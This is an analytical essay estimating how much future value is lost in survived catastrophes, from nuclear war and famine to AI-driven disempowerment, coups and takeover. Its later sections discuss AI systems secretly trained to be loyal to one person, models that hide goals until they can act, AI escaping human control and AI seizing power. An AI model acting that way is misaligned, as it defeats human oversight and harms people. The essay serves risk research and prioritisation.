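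## What numbers have researchers put on survived catastrophes?

The 2% loss in the last example is only an illustration. Researchers asked people who study global catastrophes how much of humanity's long-term potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy, and their answers ranged from 1% to 90%.

### Nuclear war and food shortages

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) examined whether preparing foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and seaweed, would protect the long-term future more cheaply than AI safety research. David Denkenberger belongs to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people when crops fail. The comparison required estimates of the share of future value lost in two kinds of disaster.

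Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for five to ten years. By one estimate, about 90% of the people who survived the attacks would then starve, assuming that trade continued but nobody sent aid or migrated. World food production could also fall suddenly by about 10%, perhaps because harvests failed on several continents at once or a new disease attacked a major crop. People in rich countries could waste less food and eat less meat, but prices might still rise beyond what the poor could pay. One estimate is that 500 million people would die.

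ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had links to ALLFED. Denkenberger used the answers in one version of the model. Anders Sandberg, a co-author who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, used his own estimates in a second version.

| Disaster | Survey mean | Survey range | Sandberg's mean | Sandberg's range |
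|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 1% to 90% | 7% | 5% to 10% |
| 10% fall in food production | 13% | 0.03% to 40% | 0.03% | 0.001% to 0.1% |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The model drew at random from the eight survey answers, so each answer made up an eighth of the draws, and the ends of the survey ranges should be the lowest and highest answers. These ends put rough limits on the medians. For nuclear war, eight answers between 1% and 90% can average 42% only if their median is at least about 15%, so the high estimates did not come from only one or two people. For the food shortage, three answers between 25% and 40% could account for almost the whole average, and the median could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 16%.

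The respondents' estimates differ from Sandberg's by a factor of six for nuclear war and more than 400 for the food shortage. Sandberg's figures make sense if lasting damage grows much faster than the death toll, so that the world almost always recovers from a moderate disaster. The survey's figures make sense if moderate disasters often lead to worse ones, such as a nuclear war that begins during a famine.

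The difference matters because moderate disasters are more common. Denkenberger puts the yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall at about 3% and of a full-scale nuclear war at about 0.6%. Multiplying chance by loss, as Beckstead does, gives an expected loss of about 0.39% of the future each year from food shortfalls and 0.25% from nuclear war. Sandberg's own figures give about 0.0003% and 0.035%, which makes the expected loss from nuclear war over a hundred times that from food shortfalls.

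If the first pair of figures held for a century, the expected loss from the two disasters together would be nearly half of the future's value. Ord estimates the total existential risk from all causes this century at one in six. Anyone who accepts both the survey's averages and Denkenberger's frequencies must believe that these two disasters threaten the future far more than all the extinctions and permanent collapses on Ord's list. It seems more likely that people who answered one question at a time did not consider what their answers added up to.

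Denkenberger and his co-authors acknowledge other weaknesses in the survey. People who already cared about food security may have been more likely to reply. People linked to ALLFED may overestimate both the damage and the value of preparing for it. Respondents estimated the "reduction in potential of humanity", a phrase that assumes a nuclear war could not leave the future better.

Estimates of lasting damage also depend on how many causes they include. An earlier version of the model counted only the collapse of civilisation without recovery. *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018) added the chance that a disaster would make global totalitarianism more likely or leave worse values for a powerful AI to preserve. Each addition raises the estimate unless the model also includes ways a disaster might improve the future.

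### A world without electricity

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar question about a worldwide loss of electricity caused by an extreme solar storm, a series of high-altitude nuclear explosions or a cyber attack. Without power, factories and fuel supplies would stop, and food would run out within months unless people quickly returned to farming by hand and with animals.

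For this disaster they relied on a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. After a presentation on the danger, the audience chose among ranges for the share of humanity's potential the disaster would destroy, including 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. The researchers replaced each range with a number near its geometric mean, so 1% to 10% became 3% and 10% to 100% became 30%. About half of the audience chose the top range, and the average was 16%. Sandberg's own average was 7%.

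The 16% average depends heavily on which number represents each range. If half the audience meant 1% and the other half 10%, the average would be 5.5%. If they meant 10% and 100%, it would be 55%. The median is more informative here. The audience split roughly evenly between the two ranges, so the median is near 10%, the border between them.

The audience also estimated the loss if governments or donors spent about $30 million on preparations, such as a backup radio network and instructions for making farm tools. Their answers imply that this would prevent about 40% of the damage, while Sandberg thought it would prevent about 3%. The audience had just heard the case for preparing, which may explain part of the gap.

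Nobody asked the audience about a disaster that disabled only a tenth of the world's industry. In the version of the model based on the poll, Denkenberger and his co-authors used the 13% average from the food survey, reasoning that such a disaster might cause a similar food shortage. That average, which came from eight people's answers to a question about food, affected the results of that version more than any other input. In Sandberg's version, which used his own figure for this loss, the cost of the preparations had the largest effect on the results.

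A world without industry would take much longer to develop artificial general intelligence, so bad values that arose after this collapse might disappear before anyone could make them permanent. A moderate disaster that left research laboratories running might allow less time for repair.

### Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that climate change and nuclear war each have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He presents these numbers as rough guides that could easily be three times too high or too low.

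Ord's estimates measure something different from the survey's, because he counts only disasters that destroy nearly all of humanity's potential. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 5%, his figure implies that about one such war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe. If that one war destroyed the whole future, the other 49 would have to destroy an average of 41% of it for the average loss across all 50 to match the survey's 42%, or about 5% to match Sandberg's 7%.

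Sandberg's estimate fits easily with Ord's, but the survey average does so only if nearly every nuclear war does enormous permanent damage that stops short of an existential catastrophe. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would do this so reliably. If industry never recovered, the loss would probably exceed 41%, and if it did recover, changes in government and values would have to account for the whole loss.

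Denkenberger and colleagues also support the survey with estimates from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the loss from a nuclear war at 30% and the loss from slow but extreme climate change at about 20%. If there were a 5% chance of such extreme warming, the expected loss would be 1%, ten times Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change. Much of the case for treating climate change as a long-term priority therefore depends on damage that would not count as existential on Ord's scale.

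### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced separate forecasts for disasters that humanity survives and for extinction. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses its results to judge whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He reports that about 170 people took part, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting short-term events. They made their own forecasts, discussed them with others of the same type, debated in mixed groups and then revised their answers. Most spent dozens of hours on the task.

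The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with all causes combined.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe that humanity survives | 8% | 14% |
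| Chance of non-recovery at which the two risks are equal | 12.5% | 43% |

The last row assumes that failing to recover would destroy the whole value of the future. If c is the chance of a catastrophe and e is the chance of extinction, survived catastrophes do as much expected damage as extinction when

r × m = e / (c − e),

where r is the chance of non-recovery and m is the share of value lost in that case. For superforecasters, the right-hand side is 1% divided by 8%. If non-recovery cost only a fifth of the future's value, they would need to think it 62.5% likely before the two risks matched. Specialists could not reach equality at all, since even a certain loss of a fifth is less than 43%.

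The product r × m is the average loss from a survived catastrophe, which the ALLFED survey was meant to measure, so the two sets of figures can be compared. The survey's 42% for nuclear war is almost exactly the specialists' break-even point and more than three times the superforecasters'. Sandberg's 7% is below both. These comparisons are rough, because a disaster that kills 10% of humanity would probably do much less lasting damage than a full-scale nuclear war. The last two rows of the table also come from subtracting and dividing medians that different people may have supplied.

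People who think extinction is very unlikely have the most reason to worry about survived catastrophes, relative to extinction. The contrast between forecasters is especially large for engineered pandemics. Clancy calculates that specialists' forecasts imply a yearly death rate 20 times as high as superforecasters' do, and a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high. The ratio of extinction risk to deaths is therefore about seven times higher for the specialists, so by their forecasts survived pandemics would need to cause an average lasting loss about seven times as large to matter as much as extinction.

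The median superforecaster also gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and a 3.62% chance that a natural one would. Specialists gave 10.25% and 8.14%. These forecasts do not cover what would happen to the survivors' institutions, and the tournament had no question about the future's value. Clancy thinks the forecasts are the best anyone could feasibly produce, but notes that the two groups still disagreed widely after months of argument.

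### A debate and a unit of measurement

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a week-long debate on whether extra work does more good by making "our extinction" less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. Readers voted on a statement about this question, and Tremlett (2025) invited five people to discuss it in writing in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. The organisers defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI systems.

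This definition alone produced huge differences in the estimates. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he found it hard to imagine an AI disaster that left no survivors, not even AIs. MacAskill preferred to estimate the chance that humanity would pass the point of no return, meaning that people and most other mammals would die out and no intelligent species would ever replace them. He guessed 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide pause in AI development, estimated about 90% without one, because he did not think AI successors would count as life that matters morally.

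MacAskill also thought lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thought extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not considered the question much. He doubted that a species with accumulating culture like humanity's would evolve again, so he suggested an engineered pandemic might be the most important route to extinction.

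The votes don't show what share of future value people thought a survived catastrophe would destroy, because the statement was about where extra work should go. A voter might think a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction and still favour preventing extinction, because nobody knows how to prevent dictatorships. MacAskill argued for improving the future instead. Valuing each American life at about $10 million, he calculated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. He expected extinction prevention to attract money as the dangers became clearer, while work on improving the future stayed neglected. Other participants doubted that a value of life designed for decisions such as road safety could apply to extinction.

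Some contributors to the forum have proposed pricing every harm in *units of extinction*. Let p be the chance that humanity reaches a flourishing future, such as lasting settlements around many stars, and let p_C be that chance after a catastrophe C. The price of the catastrophe is then

(p − p_C) / p.

Extinction counts as a loss of one unit, and a disaster that halves the chance of flourishing counts as half a unit. These numbers are the fraction of future value lost if every flourishing future is equally good and all others are worth nothing. A disaster that made the future worse than extinction would count as more than one unit, and one that improved humanity's prospects would count as a negative loss.

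The measure is useful because it separates recovery from what comes afterwards. Suppose humanity needs another 100 years of dangerous technology before it is safe, and each year brings a 0.3% chance of a collapse that would end its hopes. Its chance of reaching safety is 74%. Now suppose a nuclear war sets civilisation back, and survivors completely rebuild today's technology. Because the most accessible fuels and ores are gone, progress is slower, and they need 300 dangerous years instead of 100. Their chance of reaching safety is 41%, which is about 45% lower, so the war counts as 0.45 units of extinction even though civilisation recovered.

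These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 300 years. Survivors might progress faster if they inherited working solar technology and refined metal from the ruins, or if the war frightened them into disarming. The calculation also treats every flourishing future as equally good, so it leaves out the discriminatory constitution and any other loss of quality.

Researchers taking part in the debate week outlined a broader model, with one curve for the risk of extinction over time and another for the value of each year in which people survive. An arms-control treaty might lower extinction risk, for example, while better government might raise the value of the years people survive. The model would also include how long each change lasts, what it costs and whether it might backfire. Because the curves are separate, the model could score a world dictatorship that reduces extinction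 risk but makes life worse, though someone would still have to estimate both effects.

### Averages, shared assumptions and missing feedback

A few extreme answers can dominate an average. Suppose one programme certainly does one unit of good, while another has a 10% chance of doing 50 units and otherwise does nothing. The second does five units on average, but the first does more good nine times out of ten. Similarly, in the study of lost industry, the average dollar spent on preparing was only a fifth as effective as a dollar spent on AI safety under Sandberg's estimates, yet there was a 76% probability that preparing was the better use of money. Under the conference poll, the average dollar spent on preparing was about 100 times as effective as one spent on AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore trusted the probabilities more than the ratios.

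They also tested how many inputs had to change before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. They had to set four of Sandberg's inputs to pessimistic values at once, or seven in the version based on the poll. But they took those values from the ends of the same ranges, so the test would not show whether everyone who supplied a range was too confident or shared the same mistaken picture of how societies recover.

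The estimates come from a small circle of people who probably share assumptions. Sandberg and Ord worked at the same Oxford institute, the conference audience belonged to the effective altruism movement, and 80,000 Hours advises people in that movement. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among historians, demographers and political scientists working independently would be.

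Feedback is harder to obtain than independent judges. The tournament's organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for some later questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Weather forecasters become reliable by making thousands of predictions and checking them the next day. Nobody can check an estimate of the share of the future a war destroyed, even if it is ten times too high, because they would have to see how the future turned out and know how it would have gone without the war.

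Denkenberger and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which can be calculated without knowing the right answers. It compares how much a judge's answers differ between cases with how much they vary when the same case is repeated. A researcher who put the loss from a nuclear war at 42% in March and 5% in June would score badly. One who said 42% both times, and a much lower figure for a food shortage, would score well but might still be wrong about both events.

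## How do AI-driven shifts score against extinction and against full recovery?

AI-driven shifts are harder to score than war or famine, for two reasons. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave Earth without a civilisation, at least until another intelligent species evolved, but AI systems that wiped out humanity might build a civilisation of their own, which might have some value. People could also lose control of the future without any disaster, in a world that grew richer every year.

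### Disasters that heal and disasters that add up

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish severe but recoverable AI disasters from existential ones. They count a disaster as recoverable if people survive, enough of civilisation's capacity remains or can return, and people keep or can regain real influence over events. A disaster can meet these conditions even if the world never rebuilds today's institutions or technology. Recoverable disasters therefore include some that leave the future 5% worse, as well as those that leave no lasting loss.

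An AI-driven disaster scores close to zero if civilization fully recovers, as any other disaster would. Suppose faulty AI systems shut down power grids on several continents, 50 million people die, and rebuilding takes 20 years. Even if those 20 years were worth nothing, a million-year future would lose only 0.002% of its value.

That score could be misleading if each disaster leaves the world a little more fragile. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, highly advanced AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs wear down institutions and trust until a modest shock starts an irreversible collapse. Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe"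 for a single decisive event, so he would presumably date the catastrophe to the final collapse, even though on Kasirzadeh's account the smaller harms made it possible.

Dividing the blame for such a collapse among its causes is hard. Suppose a pandemic ruins civilisation permanently only if at least five earlier disruptions have weakened it. If exactly five have happened, preventing any one of them would have prevented permanent ruin, so each scores 100% and the scores add up to 500%. If six have happened, preventing any one would have changed nothing, so each scores 0%, even though together they made the ruin permanent.

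One solution is to score each disruption when it happens, by how much it raises the chance of permanent collapse. If AI trading systems set off a banking crisis that raises that chance from 1.0% to 1.2%, the crisis removes about 0.2% of the future's expected value, even if the banks recover completely. That is a hundred times the loss from the 20 years without power. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much disruption society could absorb before it became this fragile, so the 0.2% is only an illustration.

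### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss that might never involve a collapse. AI systems take over work and economic decisions, produce most of the culture people consume, and run more and more of the state. Institutions then slowly stop serving human interests. In a milder version, called relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments, welfare payments or a basic income, while almost all economic activity goes to things like vast computing projects that serve no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse.

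The size of the loss depends on the theory of value. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold, people keep a thousandth of it, and the rest produces nothing of value. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, the future loses up to 99.9% of its value. But a few billion people living comfortably on that thousandth might be much like the common-sense utopia, which on some views comes close to the upper limit on value. On those views, the loss could be close to zero.

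"Disempowerment" is also hard to define. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) treats its meaning as a philosophical question that comes before any estimate of how likely a takeover is. Sienicki and Sienicki propose that people are permanently disempowered only when they have no realistic way to take back the decisions they have handed to machines. Under this definition, a government that relies on AI advisers but can still dismiss them is not permanently disempowered.

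Kulveit and colleagues expect the drift to be effectively irreversible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that they and Kasirzadeh leave out the forces that could reverse it. In both accounts, he says, one harm reinforces another, but nobody organises, strikes or votes to stop the process. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. A widespread belief that AI is about to displace everyone could also cause an upheaval long before AI can actually displace them, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

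Resistance would make permanent disempowerment less likely, but it might also start a war, so it could replace a slow loss with a sudden one. Jedlička uses his historical examples mainly as illustrations, and they can't show how often resistance works.

The time available for resistance also matters. Suppose gradual disempowerment would reduce the future's value by half, and people have a 5% chance each year of reversing it while they still can. If they have 20 years, their chance of success is 64% and the expected loss is 18%. If they have only five years, their chance is 23% and the expected loss is 39%. Strikes, one of the oldest ways to resist, stop working once employers can replace the strikers with machines.

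Gradual loss of influence could benefit some people rather than machines. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Rose Hadshar of Forethought warned that a small elite could gain extreme power without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Checks and balances took centuries to develop and work at human speed, and she doubts that they would automatically constrain people who command vast numbers of fast AI workers.

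### An autocracy that nobody can remove

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how AI more capable than the best human experts could let a few people, or even one, seize a country rather than wait for a gradual drift. A head of state could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order with AI systems loyal only to him.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train its systems to obey him while they appeared to serve the law, and have those systems build the same loyalty into the next generation. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Finally, one group might have exclusive access to the best AI and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into a country's military robots. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the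 army stayed out, so the group might need to control only part of a country's forces.

A coup in one country is not yet a permanent loss for the world. The three researchers focus on national coups, but Davidson thinks the best route to ruling the world might begin with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. Suppose such a coup has a 20% chance of leading to world rule, world rule has a 30% chance of becoming permanent, and permanent rule would reduce the future's value by 70%. The coup's score is then 20% × 30% × 70%, or 4.2%.

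The last of those figures depends on what the ruler does. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* emphasises that almost everyone would lose any meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives, and that the concentration would probably reinforce itself. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and he thinks they are more likely to do something extremely bad, such as torturing enemies for entertainment. Even a decent dictator would prevent people with different moral views from making deals that left all of them better off.

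An invented example shows how much the worst cases matter. Suppose there are three possibilities for the value of the future under a dictator, measured as a percentage of its value without one.

| Ruler | Probability | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 50% | 60% |
| Wasteful | 45% | 10% |
| Cruel | 5% | −100% |

The average is 30% + 4.5% − 5%, or 29.5%, so the autocracy scores about 70%. But MacAskill tentatively gives suffering four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If the cruel ruler's future therefore counts as −500%, the average falls to 9.5% and the score rises to about 90%, with the chance of cruelty still only 5%.

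AI could make such a regime permanent by the means described earlier, such as copying the ruler's mind or enforcing a constitution. MacAskill adds that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could then choose to become incapable of doubt, and a dictator could do the same, which would rule out a change of heart.

### Takeover with survivors, and extinction

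AI systems might seize power for themselves. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considers how many people would die if AI systems that had gone badly against their developers' intentions gained effectively all power. He guesses that, on average, about half of the people alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

He thinks the greatest danger is industrial growth. Machines that expanded as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the planet, killing everyone as a side effect. But sparing humanity would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require giving up less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the AI systems would have such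 a preference and that it would be enough.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| AI systems with a specific motive to kill people | 4% |
| The struggle for power itself | 5% |

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about people at 10% to 15% at most. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, is closer to Greenblatt's view and suggests that training on human writing might give AI systems about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would not want to see die out. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, praises parts of Greenblatt's approach but expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone, and considers outcomes in between much less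 likely.

For anyone alive today, the difference between these forecasts is enormous. For the long-run score, it may hardly matter. Let H be the value of the future if people stay in charge, and A its value if AI systems control everything, with an empty universe at zero. If the AI systems leave people a share s of all resources, and people use that share as well as they would otherwise have used the whole, the future is worth sH + (1 − s)A. The score is therefore

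(1 − s) × (1 − A/H).

If H is 50 and A is 10, human extinction scores 80%. A takeover that leaves people a billionth of all resources scores within a millionth of a percentage point of that, and one that leaves them a tenth scores 72%. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* compares human survival on the AI systems' terms to the way we conserve giant pandas, and counts it as an existential catastrophe if the rest of the future is worth almost nothing.

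Survivors might also regain control. A 1% chance of doing so and restoring the whole future would lower a takeover's score from 80% to 79.2%. Under Greenblatt's definition, AI systems hold effectively all power, so a larger chance is unlikely.

Predicting human extinction requires a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and circumstances, so the argument must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared advanced AI with things like human intelligence and corporations. Different ways of combining the comparisons gave an average probability of 16% to 26% that AI would control the resources people control now, and 0.03% to 4% that it would cause human extinction by 2070. If the probabilities were 20% and 2%, AI control without extinction would have to reduce the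 future's value by only 11% on average to do as much expected damage as extinction. These estimates are starting points based on analogies, and he did not intend them as full forecasts.

### What would AI successors and human rulers do with the future?

The scores for takeover and extinction depend mainly on A and H. In the next table, 100 is the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and each cell gives the share of future value lost if AI systems take everything.

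| Human-led future (H) | AI-led future worth 1 | AI-led future worth 10 | AI-led future worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0% | −100% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| 90 | 99% | 89% | 78% |

People who expect human-led futures to be excellent hardly need to estimate A, the value of a future led by AI successors, because a takeover is a disaster for almost any plausible value of A. MacAskill expects a surviving future to be worth under 10% of the best feasible one, yet he treats an AI takeover as a near-total loss. He can hold both views only if AI successors would produce less than about 1% of the best feasible value. If they produced 10%, a takeover would lose no value compared with the surviving future he expects.

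His figure for H is low because he thinks the target is narrow, and there are reasons to lower it further in the cases that matter here. He notes, for example, that a world that has just escaped destruction is more likely to be badly coordinated than one that was never in danger. The online essay *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives two more reasons to value human-led futures less. If advanced AI arrives late, authoritarian governments such as China's may have more influence, and if it arrives early, a few people are more likely to end up with extreme power.

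The value of A is even harder to estimate. It depends partly on whether AI systems would have experiences at all, since a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would be worth little on any view that puts value in wellbeing. It also depends on what the machines would aim for. Davidson, in the essay discussed next, thinks their aims would be recognisable to people and broadly good, because people and AI systems learn similar concepts from the same world. His critics think training often produces aims that nobody intended, and that these will become harder to understand as the systems grow more complex.

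### Are human takeovers worse than AI takeovers?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He begins by comparing the average AI system with the average person, and expects the AI system to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch their behaviour, and even their reasoning, far more closely than any society watches its members.

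A person or AI system that seizes the world is unlikely to have average values. Suppose, for illustration, that we could score values, and that people average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 40 because we know so little about them. If both are normally distributed and only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the people who do so average about 25 and the AI systems about 7. In this example, AI systems have better values on average, but those that take over have much worse values than the people who do.

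Davidson then questions whether takeovers result from bad values. An AI system with excellent aims might still seize power if its training had failed to make it respect laws and accept correction. A takeover would show that this part of its training had failed, but would be weaker evidence about its aims. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to values, the AI systems in the example would still average 60 after a takeover and the people 40. Most of the disagreement is about how closely values and willingness to seize power are connected.

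Davidson thinks a person willing to take over the world is likely to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and may be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI system. But a dictator who already had everything would have fewer reasons to mistreat people. Davidson also expects that AI systems clever enough to take over would avoid disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

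His own largest doubt is that developers may increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward only success. Systems trained this way might want to finish projects and use resources efficiently, and could waste much of the future on things with no human value. He would still expect them to create a large amount of value, because developers would also give them some training in kindness and honesty.

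LessWrong replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* dispute several of these steps. One reader thought, with significant uncertainty, that the essay's arguments favoured human takeover. Another argued that AI systems that learn by trial and error often pick up the wrong goal, as did one that learned to recognise rulers instead of tumours. The same reader added that AI systems are much more likely than people to cause extinction, because most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people, and even a tyrant wants someone to love or fear him. As long as people exist, a terrible regime might give way to a better one.

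A third reader doubted the claim that human rulers would preserve humanity. Past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and a Hitler who could replace anyone with a more agreeable AI system might keep hardly anyone alive. This objection weakens that claim, but it doesn't show that human rulers would be worse than AI systems.

According to one comment, extra work on AI safety makes a difference only in worlds where safety research nearly succeeds or nearly fails, so someone deciding whether to do that work should not compare a typical human takeover with a typical AI takeover. AI systems that took over after a near miss would probably share some human values, so the stakes of the work would be lower than the usual comparison suggests.

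Where effort should go does not depend only on whether AI takeover or human takeover is worse. 80,000 Hours still ranks AI takeover as its top problem. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups a comparable and much more neglected danger, and thinks the case for working on them would be strong even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. If the two were equally likely, and the good done by an extra dollar were inversely proportional to the money already spent on each, a tenth of the harm would justify a tenth of the spending. Many precautions help with both, such as audits for hidden loyalties and security that stops insiders from tampering with training.

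In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through channels other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### When lower extinction risk makes the future worse

AI could also reduce the risk of extinction, for example by speeding up vaccine research or detecting new pathogens. The question is whether that reduction is worth the added risk of a bad lock-in. In an illustrative example, the chance of extinction is 3% without AI and 1% with it, but AI also brings a 10% chance of a lock-in that permanently removes 30% of the future's value. An undamaged future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0.

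Without AI, the expected value of the future is 0.97. With AI, it is

0.99 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.960.

Lower extinction risk adds 0.02 to the value of the future and the possible lock-in subtracts 0.0297, so AI lowers that value by about one percentage point. Even eliminating extinction risk would only bring the two cases level at 0.97. But small changes to the other inputs reverse the result.

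| Change to the example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Chance of lock-in is 6% instead of 10% | 0.970 | 0.972 |
| Lock-in costs 15% instead of 30% | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| Half of the lock-ins turn out to be reversible | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| Extinction risk without AI is 5% instead of 3% | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| The same lock-in has a 5% chance without AI | 0.955 | 0.960 |

The exact break-even points are a 6.7% chance of lock-in, a 20% loss, or a 4% extinction risk without AI. Nobody can estimate any of these numbers to within a few percentage points, so we can use a calculation like this to see which beliefs would have to be true for building AI to be worth the risk, but not to decide whether to build it. Someone who thinks AI is worth the risk because it would prevent pandemics, for example, must also believe that a bad lock-in is either unlikely or almost as likely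 without AI.

The last row matters because a world without advanced AI could still fall under a lasting tyranny, so only the risk that AI adds counts against it. The example also assumes that every lock-in is harmful. If two in ten lock-ins improved the future by 30% and the other eight made it 30% worse, the average loss would fall from 3% to 1.8%, and AI would come out slightly ahead.

People who care mainly about those alive today would judge the example differently. With about 8 billion people alive, a two-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction saves 160 million lives on average. The lock-in might harm some people alive today, but a permanent 30% loss would fall almost entirely on people not yet born.

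### Would a survived AI disaster improve safeguards?

A disaster from which the world fully recovered could raise the value of the future if it frightened people into taking better precautions. Suppose the chance of avoiding a permanent AI takeover is 90% and a disaster raises it to 91%. The future's expected value would then rise by up to 1.1%, hundreds of times the loss from the 20 years of rebuilding. If the disaster instead started an arms race that lowered the chance to 89%, the expected value would fall by the same amount.

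No AI disaster has killed millions of people, so nobody can say from experience which effect would be larger. Beckstead thinks people draw narrow lessons from disasters, which is one reason for doubt. For example, a disaster in which AI systems escaped human control would probably lead to better ways of controlling them, but these would not stop a president or a company director from giving harmful orders to systems that obey.

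People might also disagree about what the disaster meant. Jedlička notes that experts and the public already interpret AI risks very differently, and that such differences can grow into rival coalitions with their own demands. After the same disaster, one group might call for a pause while another decides that its country needs stronger AI than its enemies have.

If Kasirzadeh is right that disruptions add up, a disaster could both teach people something and weaken them. Suppose it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 90% to 91%, but leaves institutions so fragile that the chance of a permanent collapse from other causes rises from 1% to 2.5%. If either a takeover or a collapse would make the future worthless, the expected value of the future falls by about 0.4%.

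The new safeguards would also have to last. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a powerful leader could remove many precautions on the way to seizing power. They think government oversight and technically enforced terms of service are safer because no single person can remove them. They add that precautions against coups must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with one, so a disaster after that point might come too late to serve as a warning.

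A strong response could create its own dangers, for example if a government took control of all advanced AI. The three researchers list government centralisation among the ways a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. In a story that ends their summary, the US government puts AI development under one authority, and the project's director secretly makes every new system loyal to him. Suppose emergency centralisation lowered the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point and raised the chance of a permanent autocracy by two. If the takeover would destroy 80% of the future's value and the autocracy 70%, centralisation would lower the future's expected value by about 0.6%.
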